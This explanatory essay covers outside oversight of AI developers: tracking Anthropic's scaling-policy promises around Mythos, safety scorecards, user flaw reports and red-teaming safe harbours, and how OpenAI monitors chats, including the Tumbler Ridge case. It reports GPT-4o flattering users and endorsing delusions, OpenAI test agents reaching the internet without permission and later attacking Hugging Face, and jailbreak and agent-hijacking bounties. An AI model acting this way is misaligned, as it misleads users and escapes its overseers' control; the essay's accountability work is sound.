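Companies revise their promises, so the volunteer should save a dated copy of every version and compare it with the next. In 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic might have abandoned one of its earliest promises, about how it would handle more dangerous models. The outlet later clarified that Anthropic's web page listing the versions did not highlight the change, but a marked-up PDF linked from that page discussed it. Anyone who had saved the original could have compared the two texts without relying on Obsolete's or Anthropic's account.

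The volunteer should then write down what would break the promise, before a release, when she might be tempted to stretch the wording. She needs to know what triggers the promise, what the company then has to do, by when, and what evidence would show that it hadn't. Some statements aren't binding enough to be broken. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals but makes clear that they are "no hard commitments", so missing one would be disappointing but not a breach.

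When a model comes out, the system card is the obvious place to look, though customers sometimes reveal more about dates. If something seems wrong, there may be an innocent explanation the volunteer can't see, so she should send the company the clause, her evidence and her reading of it, with a deadline for its reply. She may not get an answer. Even Greg Casar, a US congressman with far more influence, wrote to Anthropic a second time about incidents involving its models because its first response didn't address several of his questions.

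An outside tracker's published account should quote the clause, date each piece of evidence, give the company's best defence and state how sure the tracker is. Corrections should stay visible. Anthropic does this well in its own documents. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos, it recorded that it had removed a quotation attributed to Mythos because the quotation came from a different model.

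### The Mythos dispute

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations so they could find weaknesses in critical software. On the same day it published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of the risk that the model would act against its developer's intentions. The LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the assessment probably came too late.

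The argument depends on two promises in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. In each case Anthropic had to publish a discussion of how a new model changed the analysis in its latest risk report:

- when it publicly deployed a model that it judged significantly more capable than those in the report
- within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models

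Anthropic cited the first promise in the system card and called Mythos significantly more capable than its predecessor, so it seems to have treated the April release as a public deployment. But it also mentioned in its announcement that many of its partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks. These partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies whose software runs much of the internet. The post's author saw no principled reason to call the release to some 40 further organisations a public deployment but not the earlier release to those partners, and concluded that Anthropic had probably broken its promise.

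One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the public can use the model, and they couldn't. On that reading, the April release did not trigger the promise either, and Anthropic may have copied the paragraph in the system card from an earlier card or drafted it when it still planned a general release. Another commenter was tired of such defences and thought that a company should stop making ambiguous commitments if it doesn't want people to hold it to them. The first commenter's reading is plausible, but it means that Anthropic misdescribed its own obligation in an official document. Unless Anthropic can explain why the 40 organisations counted and the partners didn't, it made a mistake in one place or the other.

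The second promise is harder to check because the 30 days run from when Anthropic determines that a model is covered, and the policy set no date for deciding that. Staff began using Mythos on 24 February, 42 days before the discussion appeared. If Anthropic had made the determination that day, the deadline would have been 25 March. Anthropic met the deadline if it made no determination before 9 March, but outsiders can't see when, or whether, it made one. It is also unclear whether the model was covered. Anthropic called the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may or may not be a significant increase.

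The author asked Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's own models, for a second opinion, and it found a strong case that Mythos was covered. The author printed its reasoning, which let readers judge the argument for themselves, and disagreed with parts of it. For example, the author pointed out that a long analysis of a risk doesn't show that the company found the risk significant.

None of the replies to the post is identifiably from Anthropic. Anthropic has since changed the policy, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) closes only some of the gaps the author listed.

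| Gap in version 3.0 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| No definition of public deployment | Still none |
| No deadline for determining whether an internal model is covered | Still none |
| A confusing footnote on which risks count for internal models | Names two: high-stakes misalignment and automated research |
| "Significant" left to judgement | Still a judgement, but Anthropic now compares the model with all those whose risks it has publicly analysed |

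On 26 May, seven weeks after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic reported that it had refined its approach to these updates. It gave no reason in its change log, so the post may or may not have contributed. Anthropic had also reworded the clause on internal models on 2 April, five days before the announcement. In its summary of that version, it described other changes, including a clearer threshold for automated AI research, but not this one. It mentioned smaller edits for style and clarity only in general terms, so a volunteer who read only the summary would have missed the new wording.

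About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could find out when the company made its determination about Mythos, but the policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the answer.

Volunteers should also check how a company responds to a breach it admits. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of cases in which it fell short of its first policy. In one case, it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit, then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed testing. The extension may have been the right decision, but a volunteer who only counts missed deadlines would record an improvement even if the only change was the looser limit.

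### How scorecards are made

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute gathered public documents and answers to a company survey until 3 June 2026. Seven outside reviewers used this evidence to grade each company from A to F in each domain, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4), while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

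Much of this depends on the institute's judgement, including its choice of domains. One domain, existential safety, covers whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of far more capable AI, and no company got more than a C− in it. If all six domains count equally, Anthropic's average over the other five must be at least about 2.8, which is a B− on the usual American scale. Including existential safety is defensible because it covers the worst possible outcome, but doing so changes Anthropic's overall letter grade.

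Reviewers also choose how much weight to give each indicator, so two of them can grade the same evidence differently. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential. This protects reviewers from pressure, but readers can't tell whether a C+ means that all seven roughly agreed or that some gave an A and others a D. The institute could publish the spread of grades without names.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

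The gap was widest in governance. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies also tended to use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing their most important decisions, such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that this wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments, and the Mythos dispute a few months later was a good example.

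The percentages that Stelling and colleagues report depend on what they count as a perfect score. Their standard comes from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the scoring. It requires assurances that older industries took decades to develop, so low scores may be natural for a young industry, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that it does a third of what safety requires.

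The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers compile, covers only disclosure. Its average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 in that edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall may not reflect greater secrecy, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Measuring the trend properly would require scoring the same companies on the same indicators each year.

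| | AI Safety Index | Framework scoring | Transparency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it judges | Safety practices, as far as the evidence shows them | Written commitments | Disclosure |
| Companies | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Top score | Anthropic, C+ | Anthropic, 34% | IBM, 95 out of 100 |
| What a high score can't establish | That the practices work | That the company keeps its commitments | That the company is safe |

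### Whether scores change conduct

Restaurants provide the best-known evidence that public grades can improve behaviour. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose, customers paid attention to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

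The last finding has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used more complete data and found that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before grading began. If a county normally has 100 hospital admissions a year and an outbreak raises that to 125, admissions fall by 20% when the outbreak ends, even if the grades did nothing. Ho and colleagues found the same apparent effect in other southern Californian counties, which had not changed how they graded restaurants.

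Customers can also stop learning much from grades. Ho's earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. Higher inspection scores might reflect cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors.

Researchers could debate the effect of restaurant grades because they had thousands of restaurants, some places without grades, and hospital records that were separate from the grades. AI has only a handful of leading companies, nearly all of which appear in the same scorecards, and no agreed way to count harm. New laws have also arrived at the same time as the scores. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the safety index after publishing a fuller framework, but approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU could explain the new framework just as well. Meta would also have gained one of those places without improving, because xAI fell from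 fourth to seventh.

There is better evidence that outside scrutiny changes what companies publish. When the transparency index's researchers asked developers for information in 2024, each developer disclosed new details on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators. In April 2026, Anthropic rewrote two unclear passages that it says readers had pointed out. After a reader criticised wording in its Mythos risk update as misleading, Anthropic clarified, three days after publishing the update, that some of its statements applied only to failures like those it had found in Mythos, not to all future risks.

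Evidence that outside tracking improves developers' conduct is weaker, and some evidence suggests that it doesn't. Anthropic and three other developers weakened their pledges to pause while outsiders were grading them. Reviewers criticised this, but Anthropic kept first place. A ranking compares companies with each other, so it can't discourage a change that all the leading ones make together.

An index's publisher could test whether its recommendations change what companies do. The summer edition makes 30 recommendations to the nine companies, such as having OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group. The institute could publish a random half of its next set immediately, hold back the other half until the following edition, and compare how many from each half the companies adopt. This would be better evidence than any available now, although it would delay some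 useful criticism by about six months and, with 30 recommendations, would detect only a large effect.

### What a good score can hide

OpenAI led the safety index in risk assessment, partly because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with varied outside testers. The index covered evidence only up to 3 June. By then an OpenAI team had already noticed agents reaching the internet without permission during tests, but the reviewers could not have known this. In July the agents attacked Hugging Face. The reviewers had graded how many kinds of test OpenAI ran, and they had no evidence showing whether it could contain the models it was testing.

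Some failures become public only because the company reports them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. While the filters were off, a scorer relying on Anthropic's descriptions of them would still have given the company credit for them. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of Anthropic's report alarming but thought moderately better of the company after reading it, because it had disclosed a lot voluntarily and he had expected mistakes at least as bad.

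If scorers mark a company down for every failure it reports, they discourage other companies from reporting theirs, but if they reward candour, a company can earn a good grade by describing dangerous practices in detail. The transparency index and the AI Whistleblower Initiative's levels for reporting channels both have the second problem by design. Grading disclosure and conduct separately would help. In the conduct grade, scorers could also penalise a failure more heavily if it came to light without the company having reported it.

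Scorers also depend on what companies tell them. The Future of Life Institute uses its survey to fill gaps in the public record, such as Google DeepMind's deadlines for answering whistleblowers, which aren't in any public policy. A company may lose marks for a good but unpublished practice if it doesn't answer, or gain marks by reporting a practice it mostly doesn't follow. A scorecard should therefore flag every point that rests on the company's word alone and show what the grade would be without those points.

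Observers have interests of their own. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and in 2015 it received $10 million from Elon Musk, who owns xAI, a rival of the other companies it grades. But xAI got a failing grade, which counts against the suspicion that the index serves him. The reviewer Sneha Revanur has a more immediate conflict. She is president of Encode, an advocacy group from which OpenAI demanded documents in 2025, and she helped grade OpenAI a year later. She may well have judged the evidence fairly, but the institute should still disclose such conflicts next to the grades and show what the company's result would be without that reviewer.

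### When a developer demands its critics' records

OpenAI's demands came out of a lawsuit by Musk, one of its co-founders, who had sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company. OpenAI used its right to gather evidence for the case to send subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for documents, to outside groups that had criticised it. In October 2025, NBC News counted at least seven non-profits that had received them.

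OpenAI subpoenaed Encode while the group was campaigning for SB 53. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home during dinner, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project, a small watchdog that tracks changes in AI companies' policies. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that OpenAI asked for records of everyone the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring, including journalists and former employees.

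Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that this raised reasonable questions about who was funding it and whether Musk was coordinating the criticism. He added that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Both groups denied that Musk funded them. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

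It was fair for OpenAI to ask who funded the groups, because the court and the public have good reason to want to know if a competitor is secretly paying for a campaign. But OpenAI could have found out from the groups' donor records and any messages to or from Musk's representatives. It didn't need a list of former employees who had talked to a watchdog. Even if OpenAI never used such a list to identify who had spoken to outsiders, an insider who heard about the demand would have reason to stay silent.

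Responding to a subpoena is also expensive for small groups. Johnston said that insurers refused to cover his organisation after the subpoena became known. Volunteers working alone would have even less protection, and many would probably drop the subject rather than hire a lawyer.

Anyone who tracks a developer's promises can prepare for a subpoena. Publishing a full list of funders removes the best reason for one and lets readers judge the observer's independence. An observer should also decide early, with a lawyer's advice, how long to keep messages from insiders, because deleting them after a subpoena arrives can be a crime. Relying on public documents wherever they are enough is safer still. The Mythos post used Anthropic's policy, system card and announcement, so a subpoena to its author would have exposed no source inside the company.

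## Reporting faults as a user

Users can use the model directly, whereas volunteers who track a developer's promises work from documents. A user who finds a fault, such as dangerous medical advice or a way around a safeguard, can send a flaw report, which describes the fault to someone who can fix it.

### What users notice and what they can't see

Rare faults turn up in ordinary use because so many people use the models. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000. A developer that tests 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. In spring 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation a week, about 5,000 would see the fault that week, but each would see it only once and might take it for a fluke.

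Users can also notice slow changes. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may realise after a month that it has stopped disagreeing with her, or her husband may realise that she has stopped asking anyone else for advice. A test made up of short conversations would miss both changes.

A user who finds a fault can't see how the company trained the model, what its internal tests found or what the model tells other people, so she can't tell whether thousands of users have the same problem or whether her own settings cause it.

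### Making a flaw report

A user may find that a chatbot approves of her plan to stop her heart medicine once she has repeated it a few times. She should first try to reproduce the fault in new conversations, with the chatbot's memory of earlier ones switched off, and count how many attempts reproduce it and how many don't. If the fault appears in 10% of attempts, it has a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten attempts and a 96% chance in thirty. A company can compare "4 times in 30" with its own tests, which it can't do with a single screenshot.

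She also needs to save the whole conversation and record the date, the model and version, her country, and whether she used the website or another product. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations for *FLARE-AI* and learned that developers need most of these details to fix a fault. Yet most of the 12 reporting systems they compared collected only the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. The date matters because a company can change a model without renaming it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT.

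(One kind of evidence is an exception. Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime even when a model generated them, so a user who comes across one should ask the authorities how to report it and not attach it to a form. Few of the 12 systems warn people about this.)

Next she decides whom to tell. If several companies' models have the same fault, she should tell each company, because Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors.

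When to publish depends on who could exploit the fault. The heart-medicine fault hurts users without any attacker, so keeping it quiet protects nobody and she can warn people at once. Attackers could use a method for extracting weapons instructions, and security researchers usually keep such details confidential for about 90 days. Anthropic asks people who find security flaws to stay silent until it gives written notice, and sets no limit on how long that may take. A reporter should therefore propose a publication date in her first message. Recipients want to know about planned publication so they can decide what to handle first, but only two of the 12 systems include a question about it.

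A user who publishes a report of a fault should say what happened, how often, in which version and how the company replied. She should leave out other people's personal details and any attack that still works. If the company fixes the fault, she should add that to the report, because later readers won't be able to reproduce it.

### Where to send it

| Recipient | Best suited to | Does the user get an answer? | Does the public learn the outcome? |
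|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | One bad reply | Rarely | Only if the company publishes it |
| Safety mailbox | A fault that needs explaining | Perhaps | Only if the company or the user publishes it |
| Paid bug bounty | A repeatable fault within the scheme's scope | Usually | Sometimes, when the company agrees to the timing |
| Shared incident database | Harm that has happened, or a fault in several companies' models | Perhaps from the editors; the developer need not reply | The report, if the editors accept it, but not always the repair |
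| Regulator | Serious harm or a broken law | Often only a receipt | If the regulator acts or publishes a summary |

A feedback button takes a second to press but records little beyond approval or disapproval, while an email lets the user explain the problem. Anthropic accepts reports of jailbreaks and other safety problems by email, but its promise in the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to acknowledge reports within three business days covers only security flaws. A version of the policy on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for companies, gave a different email address. Anthropic could easily use one address and make the same promise for both kinds of report.

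A bug bounty pays outsiders for the faults they report. OpenAI's security bounty paid for reports of 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Paying for reports of bad model behaviour is newer. When Anthropic began testing such a scheme, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for it.

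OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty in March 2026. It covers, for example, text on a web page that hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in private programmes. One of these pays up to $50,000 for a jailbreak that defeats its entire biology safeguards test. OpenAI considers other faults case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. The heart-medicine fault might not qualify, because a general tendency to agree with people has no discrete fix. Bounties therefore attract testers to faults that can be checked with a clear pass-or-fail test, and do little to uncover harms that develop slowly.

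The AI Incident Database accepts anonymous reports and publishes them, which suits a user who doesn't trust the company. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymity. Another of the three is the CERT Coordination Center, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that has long handled software flaws and can coordinate between several affected companies. OpenAI's policy for assigning entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities excludes faults in model behaviour, so an outsider can't check there whether OpenAI has repaired such a fault.

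Regulators have powers the others lack, but they may have no use for a single complaint. California's SB 53 lets the public report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, but bad medical advice would not normally count as one. A consumer protection agency might keep the user's complaint as evidence for a later case without ever telling her.

### When ChatGPT began to flatter

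OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users reported that ChatGPT had begun to praise almost any idea and even support delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests of the update generally looked good before its release, and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that an update had to pass. It gave the good figures more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

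User ratings probably contributed to the fault that users' complaints exposed. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, and someone whom the model has just encouraged in a delusion may well press thumbs-up. In a complaint, users can describe a pattern and explain why it is harmful, while a rating records only whether one reply pleased them.

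OpenAI watched user feedback and its internal signals over the weekend. Late on Sunday, about three days after the release began, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours, so the full withdrawal came about five days after the release began.

OpenAI's first explanation, on 29 April, was short, and Willison called it "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, on 2 May, which he compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage. In it OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try updates early and block a launch over behaviour problems even when the figures look good. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. Outsiders can check the announcements, but they can't see whether a tester's doubts now stop a launch.

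Users can evidently find a fault that a developer's tests missed and help get it fixed within days. But they could not have found the cause or learned that testers had doubts. The public knows about both because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

The circumstances were also unusually favourable. The update reached everyone within two days, and a single screenshot could show the fault. Journalists were already contacting Willison about it. OpenAI had an earlier version ready to restore, so it could fix the problem while customers still had a model to use. Neither a user with a one-in-100,000 fault nor one whose chatbot had become more flattering over a year would have any of these advantages.

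### Bans, lawsuits and safe harbours

The people who complained about GPT-4o encountered the fault in ordinary use, but a user who tries to reproduce a fault may be breaking the company's rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies prohibited many common tests, including jailbreaks. Companies need such terms to stop people who want the harmful output, but the terms also let companies close an honest tester's account without giving a reason.

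Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge how common this was. In the case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts.

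A lawsuit is probably less likely than a ban but would cost the user far more. US laws against unauthorised computer access and against bypassing copyright protections allow companies to sue. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of the model amounted to hacking.

The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed has two parts. In the legal part, the company backs its promise not to sue by treating good-faith research as authorised and waiving the terms that forbid it. In the technical part, the company tries not to penalise researchers' accounts, lets researchers appeal and restores any account it closed by mistake. In return, researchers must stay within the agreed systems, leave other people's data alone, promptly report what they find and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period.

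Longpre and colleagues argue that the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, since it could then withdraw protection from anyone who embarrassed it. Even a generous promise from the company can't protect a researcher from criminal charges or stop someone else from suing.

The technical part is harder to implement because an honest tester and an attacker may send the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profits could vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. That would work well for academics, but ordinary users without such a connection would still have to rely on an appeal after being banned.

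### Whether published faults help attackers

Developers worry that publishing a fault gives attackers instructions, and that attackers could claim to be researchers. The worry about instructions is justified for a jailbreak that works on many dangerous questions, because anyone can copy it the same day, while the repair may take weeks. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects only people who follow the disclosure rules. The company can still act against someone who publishes too early or uses the results to cause harm. Malicious users have little reason to respect the terms, so a blanket ban mainly discourages honest testers.

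This reply is less convincing when one successful attempt could do lasting damage. Once someone has obtained working instructions for a biological weapon, it is too late to decide that they acted in bad faith. Vetting testers in advance, as OpenAI does in its private biology programme, is reasonable in such cases but would be excessive for tests of flattery or bad medical advice.

Secrecy also has a drawback, because other developers can't fix a shared fault they haven't heard about. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that would send each report to everyone it concerns. Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports tagged with the name of one of its models.

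FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, lets users report flaws in AI systems. It accepts every kind of flaw, whether or not anyone has been hurt, following a 2025 paper by Longpre and others. The user answers at least six questions, then downloads a standard report or sends it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. The system doesn't keep copies of reports by default, because a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, but nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. Recipients are also free to ignore the reports.

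### What developers had adopted by late 2026

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. Since then, developers have added bounties more readily than legal protection.

| Developer | What it has adopted | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A safe harbour that it extended in 2024 to academic research on model safety; a public safety bounty since March 2026 | The extension left some doubt about which tests it covers; the public bounty excludes jailbreaks |
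| Anthropic | A promise not to sue good-faith security researchers; a safety mailbox; a bounty, by application, for jailbreaks of one set of safeguards | The promise excludes tests of the model's behaviour, and Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith |
| Google | A bounty that covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines | Reports about harmful content go elsewhere |
| Meta | A safe harbour for security research, as of 2024 | Meta alone decides who acted in good faith |

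OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also advised on FLARE-AI. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if someone else sues. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named no company that had adopted it, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the reporter's questions.

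Scorecards have begun to cover these protections too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) added a question on whether a developer discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith testers. The wording requires only disclosure, so a company could satisfy it by stating that it might sue them.

Someone who wants to test Claude deliberately can first ask Anthropic whether the research is allowed, using the address in its disclosure policy, and should keep the reply. But asking takes time, and it lets the company refuse the tests it would find most embarrassing.

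## Monitoring users' conversations for danger

Some users look for faults in a chatbot, and the company that runs it also checks users' messages for signs of danger. A man who tells a chatbot that he wants to kill his neighbour may be planning a murder, drafting a thriller or venting anger. The company has to judge which from the text alone. If it thinks the danger is real, it can close his account or tell the police.

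### From an automatic flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's procedure. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. Some are classifiers, which sort text into categories, and others compare uploaded files with known illegal ones. A trained reviewer then reads each flagged conversation in context, considers any relevant pattern over time, and dismisses the flag, acts on it or passes it on for closer study. If the user has seriously broken the rules, OpenAI closes the account and tries to stop the person from opening another.

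When OpenAI sees signs of serious real-world harm, it investigates further, and mental health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. It notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. But OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may hear about signs of acute distress, but they can't read the conversations.

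Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI announced a further step in October. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

| Step | Does the user find out? | Can the user appeal? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | Only that OpenAI scans conversations in general | No published route |
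| Human review | Only that reviews happen in general | No published route |
| Ended chat or paused account | Yes, by seeing it happen | Unclear |
| Ban | Yes | Yes, to OpenAI |
| Referral to the police | OpenAI doesn't promise to tell the user | No published route |
| Retention of the conversation | Only through the general privacy rules | No separate route |

Users in the EU can also challenge some decisions before an out-of-court dispute body, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

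A referral to the police can harm a user far more than a ban, yet he may never learn of it. The company has a good reason not to tell him at first, because a warning could help him hide or prompt him to act sooner. That reason no longer applies once the police have closed the case. A company could promise to notify the user after a fixed period unless the police obtain an extension from a court.

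Companies can also keep flagged conversations longer than others. OpenAI normally removes a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, with exceptions for security and legal duties. Rules that Anthropic published in 2025 allow it to keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven. A company needs some of these records to answer an appeal or recognise a repeat offender, but it has little reason to keep them after a reviewer has dismissed the flag as a mistake.

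### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that an invented chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 1 in 100,000 is planning violence. That makes 12,000 people. A filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 10,800 planners and about 1.2 million other people, so the share of flags that are right is

10,800 ÷ (10,800 + 1,200,000) ≈ 0.9%

The filter wrongly flags only one innocent user in a thousand, but there are so many innocent users that they make up over 99% of the people it flags. The percentage would be the same at a company with a tenth as many users, because the numbers of innocent and dangerous users flagged would shrink by the same proportion.

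Human review can remove most of the mistakes. A reviewer can see that the poisoning is in a novel, or that the user spent the previous hour asking about a film. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the planners they see and wrongly pass on 1% of the others. The table compares this with a stricter filter without reviewers.

| Method | Planners found | Others wrongly picked out | Share that is right | Planners missed |
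|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 10,800 | 1.2 million | 0.9% | 1,200 |
| Stricter filter: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 7,200 | 120,000 | 5.7% | 4,800 |
| First filter, then human review | 9,720 | 12,000 | 45% | 2,280 |

More than half of the people still flagged after review have planned nothing, so a company that sent all of them to the police would mostly be reporting innocent people. At five minutes per conversation, the review would also take about 100,000 hours a week, or some 3,400 people who each read for 30 hours.

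It also reduces users' privacy, because strangers would read the conversations of 1.2 million innocent people every week. If the filter made its mistakes at random, an innocent user would have about a 5% chance of having their conversations read at least once in a year. In practice, it would repeatedly flag the same people, such as crime writers and those who go to a chatbot with violent thoughts they don't want to have.

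These rates are made up, and the real ones must be very different. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports a figure that works out at about 15 referrals a week. In the example, almost 22,000 people a week get past the reviewers. Violent plans may be much rarer than 1 in 100,000, OpenAI may miss most of them, or it may refer only the clearest cases, and the total number of referrals isn't enough to tell which.

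Wrongful flags have hurt people before. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown recalls that automatic reporting of child abuse images caught parents who had photographed their own child in the bath. He expects more wrongful flags as OpenAI tightens its system.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

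OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers then considered both whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". Employees contacted the Canadian police only after they learned of the shooting, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026).

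The filter and the reviewers had therefore found the right account almost eight months early. More scanning would not have changed the decision, which depended on how much evidence OpenAI wanted before it called the police. The ban didn't keep her away either. After the police published her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting repeat offenders had missed. A company that bans a dangerous person without telling anybody can then know less about that person than it did before.

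O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that a user didn't have to mention a target, a weapon and a time. She said it would refer the same account today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of repeat offenders and periodic checks of the filter's thresholds. The minister, Evan Solomon, replied that he had "not yet seen a detailed plan", according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

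It is unclear when the criteria changed. The letter dates the change to "several months ago", and Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI had not answered repeated questions about the timing. If the change came before the shooting, OpenAI could have reviewed the accounts it had banned under the old rules and might have found the shooter's in time. The Canadian government later asked it to review past cases. A company that lowers its threshold should do so without being asked, starting with the most recent bans.

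Two months after the ban, OpenAI said in its 2025 statement on referrals that it might tell the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Al-Sibai, writing for the technology site Futurism, described people as incensed that the company was scanning their chats and could report them. Six months later, critics complained that the company had reported too little. The two complaints are compatible, because a company can read many chats and still misjudge which ones to report.

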